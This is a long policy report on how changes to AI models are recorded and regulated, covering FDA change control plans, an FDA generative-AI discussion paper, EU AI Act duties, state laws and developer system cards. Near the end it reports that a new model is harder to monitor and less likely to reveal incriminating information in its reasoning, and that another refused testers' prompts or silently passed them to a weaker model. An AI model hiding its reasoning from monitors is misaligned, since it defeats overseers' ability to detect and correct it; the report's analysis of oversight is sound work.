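A product with a change plan has at least two version histories, one for the software and one for the plan. The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorizing the device. An investigator must match the software version that caused harm with the plan version in force when the company released that software. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, because a looser plan could permit a less safe device. The FDA recommends that companies include a copy of the plan with tracked changes where they can.

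If the FDA and a company cannot resolve a problem with the change plan for a device, the agency may still authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

A company seeking 510(k) clearance that uses a competitor's device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared or approved, without any changes made under the competitor's plan. Otherwise, updates that the FDA never examined individually could become the standard for the next product. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

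Labeling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how people should use it. As the company makes changes, the label should describe them, along with the device's current performance, the data behind the update and how users will learn of it. The FDA advises companies to leave out planned changes they have not yet made. Listing an update the device does not have could make the product misbranded.

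Devices that must carry a unique device identifier need a new one for each new version or model, which helps identify the version used to treat a patient. The public summary of the FDA's decision should describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but companies may withhold trade secrets. An outsider will usually learn what kind of change a company may make but not see the training data or the code.

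### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA had meanwhile refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the refusal as a sign that the agency prefers change plans for managing updates after release.

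Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were present for 72%, or about 31 plans. For roughly one plan in four, a hospital or an injured patient could not find out from public records everything the company had promised to do. The confidential plans may still have been complete, and some of the plans predate the final guidance of December 2024.

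For 70% of the devices with a notification plan, the plan included changes to the labeling or instructions for use. Only 33% of the plans included a notice in the software itself, 30% included writing to users directly, and 18% included release notes. In all, 55% of the plans combined two or more methods. A doctor who learned to use a product last year has little reason to reread its instructions, so a company that updates only those may meet its commitment without the doctor noticing that the software has changed.

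### A lung scan model retrained under its plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors use it before deciding on invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized it and its change plan in 2024 through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes the first version, the update and the tests.

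The plan uses older names for its parts: "Pre-Specifications" for the permitted changes and "Algorithm Change Protocol" for the methods. Version 1 of the software used only the CT scan. For version 2, IMVARIA kept the original network and trained a second one that also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath). The software combines the results of the two networks, or uses version 1 if the extra information is missing.

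IMVARIA trained the new network on the same patients as version 1. It then ran both versions on a separate set of 300 patients from two American centers, of whom 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung conditions. Version 2 had to meet the original device's endpoints for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. A confidence interval also had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

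| Measure | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Fibresolve can be useful even with a requirement of 30%, which looks low for a diagnostic tool, because it only supplements other evidence and a positive result may spare a patient a biopsy. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compare it with a type of biopsy taken through the airways, which yields a diagnosis in about 36% of cases. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the image quality the product is meant for, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5% and specificity from 82.5% to 84.5%.

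Version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better than version 1 is weak. The percentage gains amount to three more patients correctly diagnosed and three more correctly cleared. The two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 classified eight of them correctly and version 1 the other two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Version 2 also misclassified two patients whom version 1 had classified correctly, which is easy to miss because both averages improved.

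The ten-point margin was generous. If IMVARIA had started with version 2 and wanted to replace it with version 1, the interval for the change in sensitivity would have run from −9.1 to +1.2. The lower bound is still above −10, and version 1 meets the other requirements, so the plan would have allowed the update in either direction. A non-inferiority test protects patients against a large loss in performance, but showing that a new version is an improvement requires a different test.

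Both versions also performed poorly among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, detecting only 11.8% of cases. These patients tend to have earlier or milder disease, and the new inputs did not improve detection among them. Because the plan's main endpoints covered all patients together, version 2 could meet them without improving in this group.

Testing both versions on the same 300 patients made the comparison precise, because each patient served as their own control. However, the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and the more often a company reuses a test set, the greater the risk that its choices start to fit those cases. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. It also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients and care. The 300 patients came from registries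 and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so their data cannot show whether Fibresolve's accuracy has drifted since then.

The case is a better record of change than almost anything available for a chatbot. A reader can learn what IMVARIA altered, which thresholds it had fixed in advance and how both versions scored on identical cases. But the update added a new kind of network and new patient information at once, so the comparison cannot show which one made the difference. Full details of the network and its training are proprietary, so only the company, or a regulator with access to its files, could repeat the training with one of the two additions left out.

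### Why so few companies use plans

Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained change plans, which suggests that less experienced companies can also manage the process. They concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from different countries to work on common approaches. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from its medical software working group, notes that a plan takes extra time to prepare, raises initial costs and can delay a launch. A company that later wants to revise the plan may need another authorization. Regulators have more to review, sometimes with no extension of their legal deadline. Companies that sell in several countries also face regulators who do not accept plans or who disagree about which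 changes need permission.

These reasons are plausible, but the forum gives no figures for any of them. To avoid delaying a launch, it proposes that a company leave the plan out of the initial application and submit it with the first request for a change. By then, the company has also seen the product in use and has a better idea of what it needs to change.

The rules suggest two more explanations. First, a plan saves effort only on changes that are large enough to need a submission, specific enough to describe in advance and modest enough to stay within the intended use, so a company that expects one such change in five years gains little from having a plan. Second, the FDA can authorize a device after its maker withdraws a disputed plan, so a count of authorized plans may miss some companies that tried to get one.

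### An international version with a different scope

The forum finalized its document, N90, on August 6, 2026. It is based on the same five principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published in 2023, and a plan under N90 has three similar parts, called the Description of Changes, the Change Plan and the Impact Assessment. Like the FDA's guidance, N90 limits changes to those within the original intended use.

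N90 applies to all medical device software, including conventional programs that don't learn from data, whereas the FDA's August 2025 guidance applies only to AI-enabled devices. But N90 is limited to software, while Section 515C covers many kinds of devices. The FDA has also issued a separate draft on plans for devices in general, which RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* describes. Al-Faruque notes that the American approach could extend to many sorts of changes to devices and to how companies manufacture them.

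N90 is also less specific, because the IMDRF leaves national regulators to define which types of change are acceptable and to set any legal requirements. Some may allow minor revisions to a plan without a new authorization, while others may forbid changes that apply to a single hospital or patient. The EU AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes that a provider defines at the initial assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

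N90 says acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The IMDRF also wants companies to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes and to confirm that the evidence still supports the intended use.

N90's wider scope makes it less helpful to anyone trying to explain a retrained model's behavior. The FDA's protocol has four components, one of them on retraining. N90's Change Plan has two, performance evaluation and update procedures, and it mentions data practices only as part of the evaluation. That makes sense for a document that must also suit software with no training data, but a company could follow N90 closely and never record which weights it was allowed to change, what objective it trained on or what triggered the retraining. The FDA's questions cover all three.

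## What regulators ask of general-purpose model developers

A predetermined change control plan works best when the company responsible to the FDA for a device also does the retraining. Makers of generative AI devices, which produce new text, images or other content, will often build on a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. In its August 18, 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public how device rules could address this arrangement.

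The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, companies may have to learn from individual authorizations what the FDA accepts, as they did with the first change plans.

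There are few precedents so far. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, points to a partial exception. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, talks to patients through a language model, but a fixed protocol determines what it does.

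### Changes the device maker did not make

The FDA distinguishes three sources of change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker may update or retrain its product, the model may keep changing in use, or the developer of the underlying model may release an update. In the last case, the device maker may not know about the update.

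The hypothetical chatbot discusses symptoms with patients and must tell them to call an ambulance in at least 99% of 1,000 test conversations describing a stroke. If its maker reaches the underlying model through an alias and the supplier redirects that alias to a newer model, the maker's design file no longer describes the product patients are using.

The FDA asked how makers should detect such updates and mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to check whether their supplier contracts cover versions, notice of updates, audit rights and what happens after an incident. A pinned version gives the most protection, though only until the supplier retires it.

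A maker without such a contract has to rely on testing. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. The answer depends on the size of the test. Suppose an update raises the chatbot's failure rate in stroke conversations from 0.5% to 1.5%. A nightly run of all 1,000 conversations would fall below the 99% requirement about 88% of the time, so staff would probably know by morning. With 100 conversations a night, failures would rise from about one every two nights to three every two nights, and it might take a week to be confident that the increase was more than chance. Either test would show that the device had got worse but not why, and any record of the cause would be with the supplier.

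The FDA is considering a range of responses to a change, from documentation in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. If a supplier updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a maker that needed authorization each time would in practice have to stay on an old version. Relying on documentation alone also has a weakness, because a maker that doesn't know what its supplier changed can record little beyond the date and its own test results.

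### Testing again after each change

Between those extremes, the FDA suggests re-benchmarking. Before authorization, the maker would test the device on a set of relevant abilities, with scoring methods and acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. After a change to the model, the prompts or the safety filters, the maker would repeat the tests and compare the results with the original ones. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) also describes periodic retesting, regular review of real conversations by clinicians, and monitoring for drift.

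Hall Render explains that the tests would apply to the finished device as patients or doctors use it, not to the general-purpose model alone. They would therefore also cover the effects of the maker's prompts and filters. Innolitics lists ten proposed areas of testing, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, and answering consistently when users rephrase a question or the tester repeats it.

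Re-benchmarking can mislead when the supplier does the retraining. The FDA acknowledges that public tests suffer from contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the questions during training. A supplier that gathers new data for each version may unintentionally add a public test to the training data for a later version. The device's score would then rise even if its answers to patients had not improved. A maker can avoid this with a private test set, but it would have to keep the questions out of the supplier's training data, which the contract would also need to address.

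A change plan might cover some supplier updates, although Hall Render notes that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance. The chatbot's maker could promise to adopt the supplier's next model only if it passes the same tests. But the FDA's guidance on change plans recommends describing the modification itself, and the maker could not do that because the supplier may not have decided yet what to change.

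The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors the exchange because a study before release measures one frozen version, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The firm sells services to companies that would save money this way, but its point about frozen versions is sound. Lenz doubts the exchange will happen. The FDA has long had guidance that allows it for other devices but has been reluctant to use it, and the monitoring ideas may require powers the agency doesn't have.

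### A confidential file from the model's developer

The FDA proposed a Foundation Model Device Master File, using "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model. A developer would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about its model, and a device maker could refer to the file in its own application if the developer agreed. FDA reviewers could read the file, but the device maker would not need to see it.

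The FDA already uses master files elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to the gel capsule around a drug. The manufacturer may not want to tell its customers exactly how it makes the capsule, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess the drug. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) had suggested the same solution for AI models that companies use to develop drugs.

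According to Hall Render, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
- results on health care tests, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates
- whether audit logs are available

Innolitics describes the commitments more specifically as promises to notify others of updates. If developers kept them, that would solve the chatbot maker's most immediate problem. The file would also help the FDA compare devices that share a model, and save developers from answering the same questions for every customer.

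The suggested file has large gaps as a record for explaining later harm. Neither summary lists the training objective, the data used for fine-tuning, or an account of what changed between versions. A file that describes the model in March may be of little use after an injury in June. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a master file does not authorize the model for any medical use, so the device maker remains responsible for showing that its product is safe. After an injury, the maker would have to investigate the model and might never have read its file.

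A more basic obstacle is getting developers to file at all. The FDA asked what would make the program useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A capsule manufacturer sells to drug companies, so a file that helps them win approval also helps it sell capsules. Medical device makers are probably a small share of a general-purpose model's customers, so its developer would lose little by not filing. Filing would also take staff time and commit the developer to giving notice of updates. Innolitics thinks openness could become a selling point, which seems most plausible for developers already competing for hospitals' business.

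### More than 500 replies

The FDA received over 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because those companies make the tools and are best able to evaluate them. That argument is strongest for changes in a model's weights, which a hospital cannot examine, and weaker for mistakes in how a hospital sets up or uses the product.

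The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to a different part of the FDA's paper. The FDA suggested placing each function on a grid by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The Chamber accepts the grid as a way to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but opposes turning it into a new system of legal classes. It also wants tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". Such tests would make change-control records more useful, since a specific task gives a clearer threshold to compare before and after an update. The Chamber's members include both device makers and foundation model developers, whose interests differ on how much the developers should disclose.

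The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Almost everyone could agree to that, but it leaves the FDA to decide which supplier changes are risky enough to need its permission.

### The documentation duty in the EU AI Act

The FDA can regulate a general-purpose model only through a medical device that contains it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the model's developer directly. Under Article 53, a developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. It must also give companies that build on the model a smaller set of information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

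Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The developer must describe the type and origin of its training and testing data, how it selected and cleaned the data, the number of data points, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It must also describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This last item, the training objective, is missing from the FDA's suggested master file and from the American state laws.

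A description of the objective still omits much of what a record would contain. A developer could accurately write that it trains the model with rewards for correctness, safety and user satisfaction, and the description would remain accurate if the developer then doubled the relative weight of user satisfaction. An investigator would need the reward settings for each version, which Annex XI does not clearly require.

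Developers must provide the full documentation only when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority requests it. A company that builds on the model gets the information listed in Annex XII, which includes the type and origin of the training data but not the training objective. The bank whose assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage could therefore learn something about its supplier's data under European law, but it would have to negotiate for information about rewards.

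Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license do not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must document more, including how they tested the model against deliberate misuse and how they adapted it through alignment and fine-tuning.

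### Filling in the form

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's Model Documentation Form sets out Annex XI as fields to fill in and marks which answers are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies building on the model.

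Two features of the form help trace changes. If a developer's model is a modified version of another company's model, the developer names the original. When a new version requires changes to the form, signatories also keep the old form until ten years after the model went on the market. An official could compare successive forms to establish roughly when a developer began using a new kind of data or training method.

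The comparison would be coarse, because the form asks for answers of a few hundred words on the main questions. The form's evidence of a model's identity also varies in quality. A developer that distributes the weights can give a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing any weight changes the hash. A developer that offers the model as an online service can instead give a web address, which may stay the same when the model changes.

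For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report. It covers the training method and data, how the model differs from the company's others on the market, and the principles the company wants the model to follow. It must also include the system prompt. Further training that materially changes the model's abilities can require an updated report, with a changelog explaining the reasons for the update. The reports concentrate on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a version that only became worse at advising people in distress might never require an updated report.

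Outsiders mainly get the public summary of training content. The Commission's template, also from July 2025, covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers name large public data sets, list the web domains they used most, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by another model. They report the amount of text in broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of words). A fine-tuning set of 5,000 conversations might contain five million tokens, less than a millionth of that amount, so adding or removing it would not change the reported band. Developers that continue training on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

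These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

### New versions and outside fine-tuners

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life starts with its large pretraining run, and any further training by the developer counts as part of the same model. A developer that retrains a model five times in a year therefore updates one set of documentation instead of producing five. However, this means a single "model" in the legal sense can include several checkpoints that behave differently.

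Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, for example by retraining it, becomes a provider with its own documentation duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification, including any new training data.

Very few fine-tunes come near that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens processed, so for the same model it depends mostly on the amount of text. If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens uses about 1/500,000 of that amount. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

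The threshold makes sense as a way to protect small companies from heavy paperwork, but it is a poor guide to which changes need a record. It is based on the computing power used in training, and a small, badly chosen set of examples can change a model's behavior a great deal while using little computing power. A company below the threshold may still have to document its fine-tuning, but only if it uses the model in an application that the Act separately classes as high-risk.

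### Planned changes to high-risk systems

High-risk systems include software for hiring, software that assesses whether people can repay loans, and many medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to cover how the provider will keep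 the system compliant as it changes.

For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants might plan to retrain it every three months on recent hiring decisions, and set limits in advance on accuracy and on differences in results between men and women. The provider would not need another assessment for retrained versions that stay within this plan, but would need one if it started using the program to decide whom to dismiss, because that changes the program's purpose.

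This closely resembles an American change plan, but differs in who approves it. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorizing it. For hiring software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that writes the list of planned changes also approves it. Riskier medical devices get more scrutiny because an independent organization, called a notified body, assesses them. MDCG (2025), an FAQ from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains that one notified body may assess a device under both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

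Annex IV requires more detail than Annex XI. The provider must describe how it selected, labeled and cleaned the training data, what the system is designed to optimize for, and how it used or modified models from other companies. The provider must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe relevant changes over the system's life. Authorities can demand this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The system must also log events automatically while it runs, but the Act requires the provider to keep those logs for only six months unless other law sets a longer period. A rejected applicant who complains after a year could find that the log of the decision no longer exists, even though the provider still has the design documentation.

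A 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties. For stand-alone systems such as hiring software, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, including medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 2013 is the American law that deals most directly with records of retraining. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a generative AI system that they offer to Californians, and to do so again before releasing a substantial modification. The statute defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

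The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, how and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The dates are particularly helpful to an investigator. If harmful behavior appeared in May and the developer first used a data set in September of the same year, that data set cannot have caused the behavior.

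However, the law requires only a high-level summary, and the developer initially decides whether a change is material. The developer does not have to say which data went into which version, or to disclose any rewards. A version that behaves differently because of a new reward signal could have the same data summary as the previous one.

Senate Bill 53, which took effect on the same day, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the European test for outside fine-tuners, this count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Before or when developers release a new model or a substantially modified version, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

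Large developers decide for themselves which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report, but each must explain how it decides as part of a published safety framework. This at least gives outsiders a written standard to hold the company to. The law does not require a description of the training data or objective. If a company removes trade secrets or security details from a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

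New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's Senate Bill 53. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterward. The amendments appear to have dropped that requirement. Those records would have given investigators a baseline for comparing two versions of a model, even without information about how the developer trained them.

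### The White House Accord

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Trump administration in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

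The auditors are thus due to be in place a month before the standards. An internal control might require a named person to approve each new checkpoint before it goes into service, and an auditor would need the approval records to check that staff had followed the rule. The contents of the standards will determine whether the companies must also keep training data, reward settings or old checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but this access does not in itself require anyone to create a record.

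The table compares what each text requires or proposes.

| Text | Training data | Objective | Fine-tuning | Changes | Access and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA master file (voluntary proposal) | Provenance | Not listed | Not listed | Commitments about updates | FDA, in confidence; device makers can refer to it with permission |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Type, origin, selection, cleaning and amount | What the model is designed to optimize for | Detailed description for models with systemic risk | Developer keeps documentation up to date | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
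| EU Code of Practice form (voluntary) | As in Annex XI | As in Annex XI | Names the original model if another company made it | Developer keeps earlier forms | As in Annex XI; ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU public training summary | Main sources and broad size bands | No | Data included in the summary | Update every six months, or sooner if significant | Public |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Origin, selection, labeling and cleaning | What the system is designed to optimize for | How the provider modified other companies' models | Planned changes and relevant changes over the system's life | Authorities; ten years for documentation, at least six months for logs |
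| California Assembly Bill 2013 | Summary covering twelve points | No | New summary if it materially changes the system | New summary for each substantial modification | Public; no set period |
| California Senate Bill 53 | No | No | Counts toward the compute threshold | New report for a substantially modified model | Public, with redactions; five years for redacted information |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | No | No | Similar to Senate Bill 53 | Similar to Senate Bill 53 | Mostly public, with redactions |
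| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Internal-control standards due January 31, 2027 | Outside auditors; no retention period yet |

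## Surveys of what developers publish about versions and training

Developers published descriptions of their models and data for years before any law required it, and outsiders still depend mostly on those documents to learn how a model changed. Surveys find that the documents contain a good deal of information about how models perform in tests, much less about training, and almost no promises that a model will stay the same.

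### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply to describe each component. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, and who will maintain it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which provide similar documentation for trained models. A card lists the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its accuracy for different groups of people.

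Both formats leave some room to record changes. A datasheet includes questions about whether the creators will update the data set and keep old versions available, and a model card has a place to note how a version differs from earlier ones. But their main purpose is to help someone decide whether to use a data set or a model, and a description of the current version is enough for that. An investigator who wants the history has to compare two cards. If the newer card leaves out a detail, the developer may have changed something or may have written less.

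General-purpose models add another difficulty because developers train them on many data sets. Even a complete datasheet for each data set would not show which ones went into a model's March version and which went into its June version.

The leading laboratories now publish system cards, longer documents released with a new model that also cover the safeguards around it. The cards consist mostly of test results, especially on dangerous abilities, misuse and whether the model follows its developer's rules.

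### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies' public disclosures since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could contest their scores before publication.

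| Area | Average of 13 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Properties of the data (size, languages, subjects, outside access, replicability) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Release, including change logs and version rules | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 100% |

Eight companies scored zero for disclosing the properties of their data. About half disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions of the survey. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model.

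The companies did better on model changes, partly because the questions were easier. All 13 earned the point for a change log, but the definition requires only that a company publish one, so a page of feature announcements could apparently score as well as a careful account of each retraining. At least six companies (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues point out that customers of such companies may struggle to understand what changed or to make sure they are using the right version.

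The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the index could explain much of the fall, since the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added new companies. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, and some had clearly withdrawn information. In 2024, Amazon said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later, it said it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models, although its platform labels each model with its life cycle stage.

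Companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited trade secrets and the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in sources a company is known to use. IBM's total of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. It also put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, and rivals probably have less to learn from a model of that size than from the largest ones.

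### System cards from 2026

Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about training data to improve once European law required public summaries. OpenAI published both a system card and a European summary for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, so the model allows an early test of that expectation.

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three paragraphs long. On data, OpenAI writes only that it used diverse data sets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had named the kinds of source: the public internet, partner organizations, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

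The same section explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but it does not describe the rewards. In the card's overview, OpenAI attributes better behavior to improvements in areas including the mix of pretraining data and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. The overview does not describe these changes, which an investigator would want to examine.

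OpenAI is much more forthcoming about results. On one test of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, the defense rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for the new model, so roughly one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. OpenAI also reports that the new model is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Readers can learn a lot about how the new model behaves differently, but not which change in training produced which difference.

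The baseline in these comparisons also changes. OpenAI warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it continually iterates on its models and uses recent snapshots for comparison. FDA change plans include a comparison with the original device, but a reader of these cards would need the older cards to make that comparison, and OpenAI cautions that scores from those are generally not comparable.

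The Astra card has a change log with six entries from its first month, all about the document itself. OpenAI corrected the scores on a health test after finding a misconfiguration, rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded, removed a chart and added appendices about related products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has a similar log, which lists corrections to chart labels and changes from British to American spelling. Such corrections are good practice, but they don't show when a model's weights changed.

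OpenAI publishes separate documents for some later releases. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 29, 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. A reader could piece together a partial history from these documents.

Anthropic's cards raise the different problem of knowing which model a name refers to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released the previous generation the same way. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some of the outside testers' prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every prompt, so a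 score there would be weak evidence of Fable 5's own performance.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, contains more information about data than the system card's section on training. It gives the dates of web crawling (about March 2013 to May 2026) and the latest date of any data collection, August 6, 2026, four weeks before release. OpenAI names one large public data set, Common Crawl, and says it may train on people's conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings. It also generated some of the training data with earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those models turned out to have a fault, investigators would have reason to check Astra for it.

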